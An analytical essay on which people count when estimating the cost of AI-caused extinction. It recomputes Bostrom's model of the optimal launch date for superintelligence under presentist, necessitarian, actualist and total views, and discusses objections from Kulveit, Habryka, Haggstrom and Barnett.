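In his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom describes a person-affecting form of utilitarianism on which people have duties mainly to those who exist now and those who "will come to exist". This view covers more people than the existing-person perspective in his 2026 article. But when he estimates the loss from extinction on this view, he counts about 40 lost years of life for each of the six billion people then alive and leaves out everyone born later.

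The rule and the calculation don't conflict, because Bostrom is considering a sudden extinction, which would leave no time for anyone to be born before it. The calculation doesn't show how he would have treated a catastrophe several decades away. "Will come to exist" can be read in a necessitarian or an actualist way, and on the actualist reading Chloe counts if humanity survives. But Bostrom says that on the view he is describing, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse, which seems to leave her out.

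In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a representative individual would give up in every period to be sure of an indefinite, prosperous life with advanced AI instead of facing a risk of extinction. They find that the individual would give up 70% or more to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This result assumes that the value of extra consumption falls fairly slowly as people get richer. If it falls faster, the planner in their model either prefers not to build the AI or would give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

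When extinction is immediate, the individual in the model can represent anyone alive now, so a presentist can use the result. But Growiec and Prettner also calculate the value of avoiding an extinction that AI causes after 100 years. With ordinary lifespans, almost everyone alive today would already be dead by then. The individual in the model is still alive because their life has no fixed end. This could describe someone alive today whom medicine has kept young, which would make the estimate presentist but dependent on a very optimistic forecast. It could also describe a family line in which children replace their parents, in which case most of the benefit goes to people not yet born. The mathematics could be the same on both readings, so we can't tell which people the estimate counts.

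By contrast, the 2026 forum post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* explicitly counts "Not just the current 8 billion" but later generations too. It discounts each later generation by the chance that something other than AI has already ended humanity. With 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance of extinction in each, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent, the total is about 90 billion people, or roughly 8 billion + 0.5 × (3.3 billion ÷ 0.02).

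This is a modest longtermist estimate, and more than 90% of the people it counts do not exist yet. The author compares it with the roughly $4,000 that GiveWell's charities spend to save a life. A fair comparison would also count the descendants of the children those charities save.

### Shifts, rounding and undecided cases

| Estimate | Population and period | Rule stated | Rule the arithmetic follows | Verdict |
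|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2003 article | 6 billion, sudden extinction | People who exist or will come to exist | Presentism | Undecided for later dates |
| AI calculation in the discussion below Plant | 8 billion, 50 years | People alive now or born in the writer's lifetime | Headcount | Consistent |
| Reply about factory farming in the same discussion | Future hens, 50 years | Beings alive today | Everyone alive in the period | Real shift, admitted |
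| Lewis | 7.6 billion, one year | Several, listed separately | Any of them | Consistent |
| Lifland on AI | 8 billion, a century | Current lives only | Roughly a headcount | Real shift |
| Reply to Sanjay | 8 billion, 30 years | People and animals alive today | Roughly a headcount | Rounding, about one eighth |
| Shulman and Thornley | 330 million Americans, ten years | The present generation | Presentism, after the 80% check | Consistent, except in a footnote |
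| Jones | A representative American, ten years | People already alive | Presentism | Consistent |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | One individual, up to 100 years | None | Depends on who the individual is | Undecided |

The one-day estimate would also pass, as rounding, and so would the LessWrong post, because it concerns one living person. The most careful estimates of 2025, by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley, keep to presentism where it affects their conclusions. The real shifts are in forum posts and comments, which people wrote quickly and other readers soon corrected.

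The two shifts in the table more likely happened because "8 billion" is easy to remember and few people think about births and deaths when they multiply it by a risk. Neither shift looks like an attempt to make AI safety seem more valuable, since Lifland's error worked against his own thesis and the 2017 commenter changed rules in favour of hens.

The shifts are also small compared with these authors' other disagreements. Lewis's average cost of $9,200 per life-year is more than 1,000 times the $8 implied by Lifland's figures. Lifland assumes ten times as much risk and a total cost of $3 billion to remove a hundredth of it, whereas Lewis's project would have to spend $1 billion every year for a century. These two differences account for a factor of more than 300. Replacing Lifland's headcount with a presentist's population would narrow the gap by a factor of only 2.6.

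## Whether to delay advanced AI under each rule

The published estimates cover the people AI might kill, but a near-termist deciding whether to slow AI down also has to count the people it might save. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, everyone who dies during a delay would miss the chance to benefit.

Bostrom set out this trade-off in a February 2026 working paper. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die each day without it. His models cover only existing people, so they show what presentism implies about delay. We can then change the rule and keep everything else the same.

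### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares the 40 years that people have left on average without superintelligence with the 1,400 they would have after a successful launch. The second figure assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

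(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below about 97%.

This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. Bostrom calculates that the highest tolerable risk would be 33% if a successful launch extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60. He adds in a footnote that the risk can also be read as the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a launch certain to kill half of humanity is as bad as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone, although only the first is certain to leave survivors who can have children.

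### The best launch date

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, a constant 1/40 of the people who count die each year before launch (m0), and 1/1400 die each year afterwards (m1). The risk of a fatal launch, P, falls at a continuous rate k, which is about 0.105 if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

We can find the best date by asking what a little more waiting would cost and gain, expressed as a rate per year:

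- **Cost:** a share m0 of the group dies before launch. Each of them had a 1 − P chance of gaining 1,400 years.
- **Gain:** the risk falls by kP, which is worth 1,400 years to each survivor for every unit of risk removed. Everyone also lives through the year of waiting.

At a risk of 50%, a year's delay costs an average of 17.5 life-years per person and gains about 75, so it is well worth waiting. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and the cost grows because a launch is more likely to succeed. The two are equal when

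m0(1 − P)/m1 = kP/m1 + 1, so P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, this means launching when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years, the same as in Bostrom's table. The average person can then expect about 910 more years of life, compared with 700 with an immediate launch.

The formula also reproduces Bostrom's waits of 8.1 months for a starting risk of 20% and 3.9 years for a starting risk of 50% with 50% progress a year. One entry in his table seems to be a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress a year, he gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4 years. The 14.3-year figure is correct for a starting risk of 80%.

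Bostrom also accounts for discounting, better quality of life and a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, where that system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years between completing the system and deploying it widely. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but warns that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by pushing AI development into military programmes.

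### When newborns replace the dead

Now suppose we change only who counts, from people alive today to everyone alive at the launch date. Enough children are born to replace those who die, so the group never shrinks and the sum no longer includes a loss from waiting. Waiting still brings a gain, because each year of delay lowers the risk and everyone alive lives through another year.

Waiting therefore always wins, whatever the starting risk and however slow the progress. Even if AI were perfectly safe, this rule would favour putting off the launch for another year, and then another. (The result depends on leaving out discounting and quality of life. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, this group would launch after 14.5 years, compared with 6.7 in Bostrom's table for people alive today.)

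This calculation brings in part of the total view, although it resembles the headcount at the date that many near-termists use. Suppose Ana dies in 2030 while humanity waits, and Ben is born in 2031. Ben's chance of another 1,400 years replaces Ana's, so her death doesn't change the total. On a person-affecting view, Ben's birth cannot make up for the centuries of life that Ana has lost.

The calculation also counts children born between 2027 and 2040 only if the launch is delayed. If a launch in 2027 succeeded, Ben could still be born in 2031 and live for 1,400 years, but the calculation would leave him out because he was not alive at the launch. It would include him if the launch happened in 2040. The calculation therefore credits delay for children who might have been born anyway.

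A consistent total view also counts children born after an early launch, so Ana's death is again a loss. Suppose that 100 quadrillion people will live 1,400 years each if humanity survives, and that longer lives do not reduce the number of later births. With 10% safety progress a year, a believer in the total view would wait about 160 years to launch, until the risk had fallen to about one in 50 million.

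### If Ben would exist either way

A necessitarian has to ask whether Ben exists under every launch date being considered. People are now choosing when the possible catastrophe would happen. If they launch in 2026 and everyone dies, Ben is never born, so he is in the same position as Chloe.

Suppose that the launch date does not otherwise affect who is born, and that safety work never makes a safe system dangerous. If AI would be safe even in 2026, Ben exists whether it launches early or late. He is better off with an early launch, since he might die before a late one. If AI would be fatal in 2026, he exists only if people wait, so the necessitarian doesn't count the life he would gain.

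Counting Ben as a necessary person therefore makes the best wait shorter. If annual births equal 2.5% of today's population, the wait falls from 9.4 years to about 8.3. A near-termist who included Ben to give more weight to preventing his death has a reason to accept more risk, because the only loss that counts for Ben is the one from delay.

The effect is much larger when the choice is between launching now and never launching. If a launch succeeds, everyone born later gains more than 1,300 years compared with a world without superintelligence. If it fails, they never exist, which a necessitarian doesn't count as a loss. With 100 quadrillion later people, a necessitarian would accept the launch even if humanity had only one chance in 400 million of surviving it. As with Thomas's view, only a separate time limit would avoid this result.

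If the launch date changes which children are born, a narrow necessitarian excludes nearly all of them and arrives at a delay very close to Bostrom's 9.4 years. A wide necessitarian, who counts places in the population instead of particular people, again arrives at 8.3 years, and at the same extreme result when the choice is between launching now and never launching.

Under actualism, there may be no single best launch date. Suppose the choice is between launching immediately and waiting 50 years. Waiting cuts the expected remaining life of people alive today from 700 years to about 430. But if people wait, later generations are more likely to exist, and on the version of actualism that adds up well-being, their lives count in favour of waiting. If people launch immediately and everyone dies, those generations are never actual, so their lives don't count. A weak actualist could therefore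 permit either choice. But if existing cannot be better for anyone than not existing, she agrees with the necessitarian.

| Who counts, with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress a year | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Necessary people, if the date changes who is born | About 19% | About 9.4 years |
| Necessary people, if it does not | 21% | 8.3 years |
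| Actual people, if existing can be better for someone | Depends on the choice made | No single answer |
| Everyone alive at launch, with newborns replacing the dead | None | Endless |
| Everyone who could ever live (total view) | One in 50 million | About 160 years |

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and this affects whose deaths a necessitarian counts. If the earliest possible date were 2035, Ben would be four by then under every option, so his death would count in full. In Bostrom's model, including him doesn't change the risk at which people should launch, because everyone has the same annual chance of dying. It would change that risk if the model used realistic death rates, which vary with age.

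### A wait of 300 years for people alive today

Some of the waits in Bostrom's tables are far longer than a human life. With a starting risk of 80%, safety progress of 0.1% a year and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best wait is 300.4 years. At his constant death rate, about 0.05% of today's people, or 4.6 million out of 8.34 billion, would still be alive by then. Another entry is 825 years, after which about nine people would be left.

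For people alive today, the 300-year entry in effect means that they should not launch in their lifetimes. Almost none of them will live to see that date, and the discounted value of waiting 300 years exceeds that of never launching by only about three minutes of life per person.

The model ignores ageing and assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. It would also leave about 8% of today's people alive after a century, when in reality hardly any would be. The average remaining lifespan of 40 years is reasonable, but the model puts too many deaths near the start and too few in the middle of the century.

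We can correct for this by replacing m0 in the formula with the actual death rate of the people whose deaths count. About 0.74% of the population now dies each year. At that rate, a year's delay is about as bad for people alive now as an extra 0.74 percentage points of extinction risk, and people should not launch advanced AI until the risk has fallen to about 6%.

But people on the 2026 list will die at a higher rate as they age. Judging by the survival figures used for the death tolls above, their annual death rate will reach roughly 1.2% in the early 2040s. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a presentist should launch after about 16 years, when the risk is just under 10%. Using real ages therefore changes the presentist's answer by more than six years, while counting Ben as a necessary person changed it by only one.

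### How new cohorts could reopen the plan

In Bostrom's model, people who review the plan later have no reason to change it. Whoever is alive will want to launch when the risk falls to 19%, so they won't keep postponing even though the average person always has 40 years left.

The plan is less stable with real ages. By 2042, about 2 billion people will have been born since the decision. Few of them will be close to death, so they lower the whole population's death rate to roughly 1%. A presentist who counts everyone alive in 2042 will prefer to wait roughly another year and a half, until the risk is about 8%. The time inconsistency described earlier therefore leads to more delay in this case.

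Bostrom describes a stronger version in a footnote. If the people who control deployment are never very old or very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades. By the time their chosen date arrives, a new cohort with its own reasons to wait may have replaced them, so the delay can continue even if no individual ever changes their mind.

Suppose a panel of 35-year-olds who care only about their own lives decides when to launch advanced AI. Their death rate is 0.2% a year and doubles every eight years. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would plan to launch after about 18 years, when they are 53. But if younger people keep replacing them, so that the panel is always 35, it would launch after about 35 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the original panel would launch after about 17 years and the constantly renewed one after about 154.

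Bostrom thinks competition between AI developers would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The example gives some support to that concern and shows why a promise to delay "for the sake of people alive today" is ambiguous, since the people alive when the delay is due to end may want something different.

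### Kulveit and Habryka's objections

In a comment on Bostrom's LessWrong post, Jan Kulveit objected that the models leave out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. He argued that in the surgery analogy, a utilitarian planner decides when to operate without regard to the patient's own preferences. He also expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI, despite its caveats.

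Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, and his paper suggests that these might roughly cancel out. He left people's wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of existential risk.

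The reply about families works for people who are already alive, since young people care about their parents too, but it fails for interval births. Ana may hope for grandchildren, but Ben has no wishes about Ana before he exists, so nothing balances hers. If we count people's hopes for children they have not yet had, this should favour more caution than Bostrom's models include.

Oliver Habryka objected more harshly in the same discussion. He compared the person-affecting stance to that of someone who does not want to die and is indifferent to killing others, and called it "deeply sociopathic". He also argued that the choice of ethical framework largely determines the answer in advance. In his view, if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on "extremely tenuous chances of immortality", and humanity would probably be extinct.

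The comparison with a killer seems unfair to a theory that gives equal weight to every living person. The historical argument is also overstated, because the simplest model rejects any gamble with less than about a 3% chance of success. But the model does accept a 95% risk of extinction for a 5% chance of long life, which is still alarming. Another commenter defended person-affecting views as sincere attempts to formalise altruism, but agreed with Kulveit that it was odd to combine one with such a narrow account of well-being.

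Bostrom replied that he had already stated the restriction to existing people in his title. He also argued that voters and governments act more as if they want to benefit existing citizens than as if they give equal weight to all possible future people over eons. Habryka pointed to climate regulation and nuclear waste as cases where governments plan for the unborn. He added that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until death.

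The infertility case tests whether Chloe matters, since nobody dies early and she is never born. It doesn't show that governments would count Ben. The evidence about long-term planning is more relevant to that question, because climate policy protects many people who will be born in the next few decades. Bostrom contrasts current citizens with all possible future people and doesn't treat those people as a separate group, even though they are the group near-termists most need a view on.

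Other commenters asked about safer ways to extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, would make a later launch better for existing people. Under the formula, if medicine halved the constant death rate he assumes before launch, the wait starting from a 50% risk would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3. One commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such progress is. This is a serious gap, because near-termists could fund medical research instead of accepting a high risk from AI.

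### Haggstrom on consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom also objects to Bostrom's focus on people alive today, especially because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism. He calls the passage where Bostrom adopts this perspective "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that his models seem to support. Haggstrom holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the longtermist one for later.

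Haggstrom doubts that the models reflect what living people want. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people who value each extra year less than the one before, but in the case with discounting and better quality of life, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to only 8.4. Haggstrom may be guessing about public opinion, but if he is right, this adjustment is much too small.

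He would therefore require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom's paper contains no such requirement, though he told Kulveit that analysing the trade-offs is separate from deciding who should make the choice. A consent rule also needs a voting date. A majority in 2026 could not consent on behalf of the 2 billion people born by 2042, and a second vote among everyone alive at the launch could have a different result, for the same reason that new cohorts might reopen the plan.

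### Barnett's case against a pause

Matthew Barnett, who started the AI company Mechanize, welcomed Bostrom's paper and went further. He wrote that people should usually act to benefit "the billions of people alive today, or people who will soon exist", instead of giving them negligible weight because of speculation about the next few million years. He argued that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. In his view, someone who blocks a cure harms him if he then dies of cancer, much as if they had held a gun to his surgeon's head.

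Barnett says his case depends in large part on the risk being low. Separately, he rejects longtermism because, under it, everyone now alive would count for almost nothing compared with more than 10^23 potential future people. He also doubts that most people care enough about humanity's distant future to put it ahead of avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive, and cites falling birth rates as evidence.

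These arguments support leaving out Chloe and the distant future, but they don't settle how to count Ben. Barnett's principle includes people who will soon exist, but he describes the harm of a pause as falling on people already alive. The two groups can have opposite interests. Suppose the risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year. At today's average death rate, an immediate launch is best for the present population as a whole, but the 35-year-olds on the panel would do best to wait about six years. A healthy child has even less to gain from an early launch, since children in rich countries already have a death rate at least as low as the one Bostrom expects after a successful launch.

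Ben's interests therefore depend on the date again. If AI could be launched safely before he is born, an earlier date can only help him. If the launch would happen when he is nine, he would usually gain from delaying it for more safety work. Barnett can combine the two groups without much error if AI is safe and arrives very soon. For a launch in the 2040s, Barnett would have to weigh an old person's need for a cure against a child's interest in waiting.

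Barnett gives a different argument in later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, which concerns neither group. He compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880 and predicts that most future relationships, discoveries and joys will belong to digital people. He argues that even if AI displaced humanity, the outcome would matter for the digital people too. He still thinks violence against humans would be a terrible tragedy, and he predicts peaceful coexistence.

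Almost none of these digital people exist yet, and whether they ever will depends on what people decide about AI. A presentist or a narrow necessitarian therefore cannot count their happiness as a reason against a pause. Barnett does not claim to be a strict presentist, so he can take a wider view. But if the happiness of digital people who might never exist is a reason to build AI, Chloe's life should also count as a reason to make sure that AI does not kill everyone first.

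Barnett has acknowledged that he has a financial interest in AI, but says he formed his main views before he stood to profit. That interest is a reason to check his estimate of the risk carefully, but it is irrelevant to whether Ben should count.
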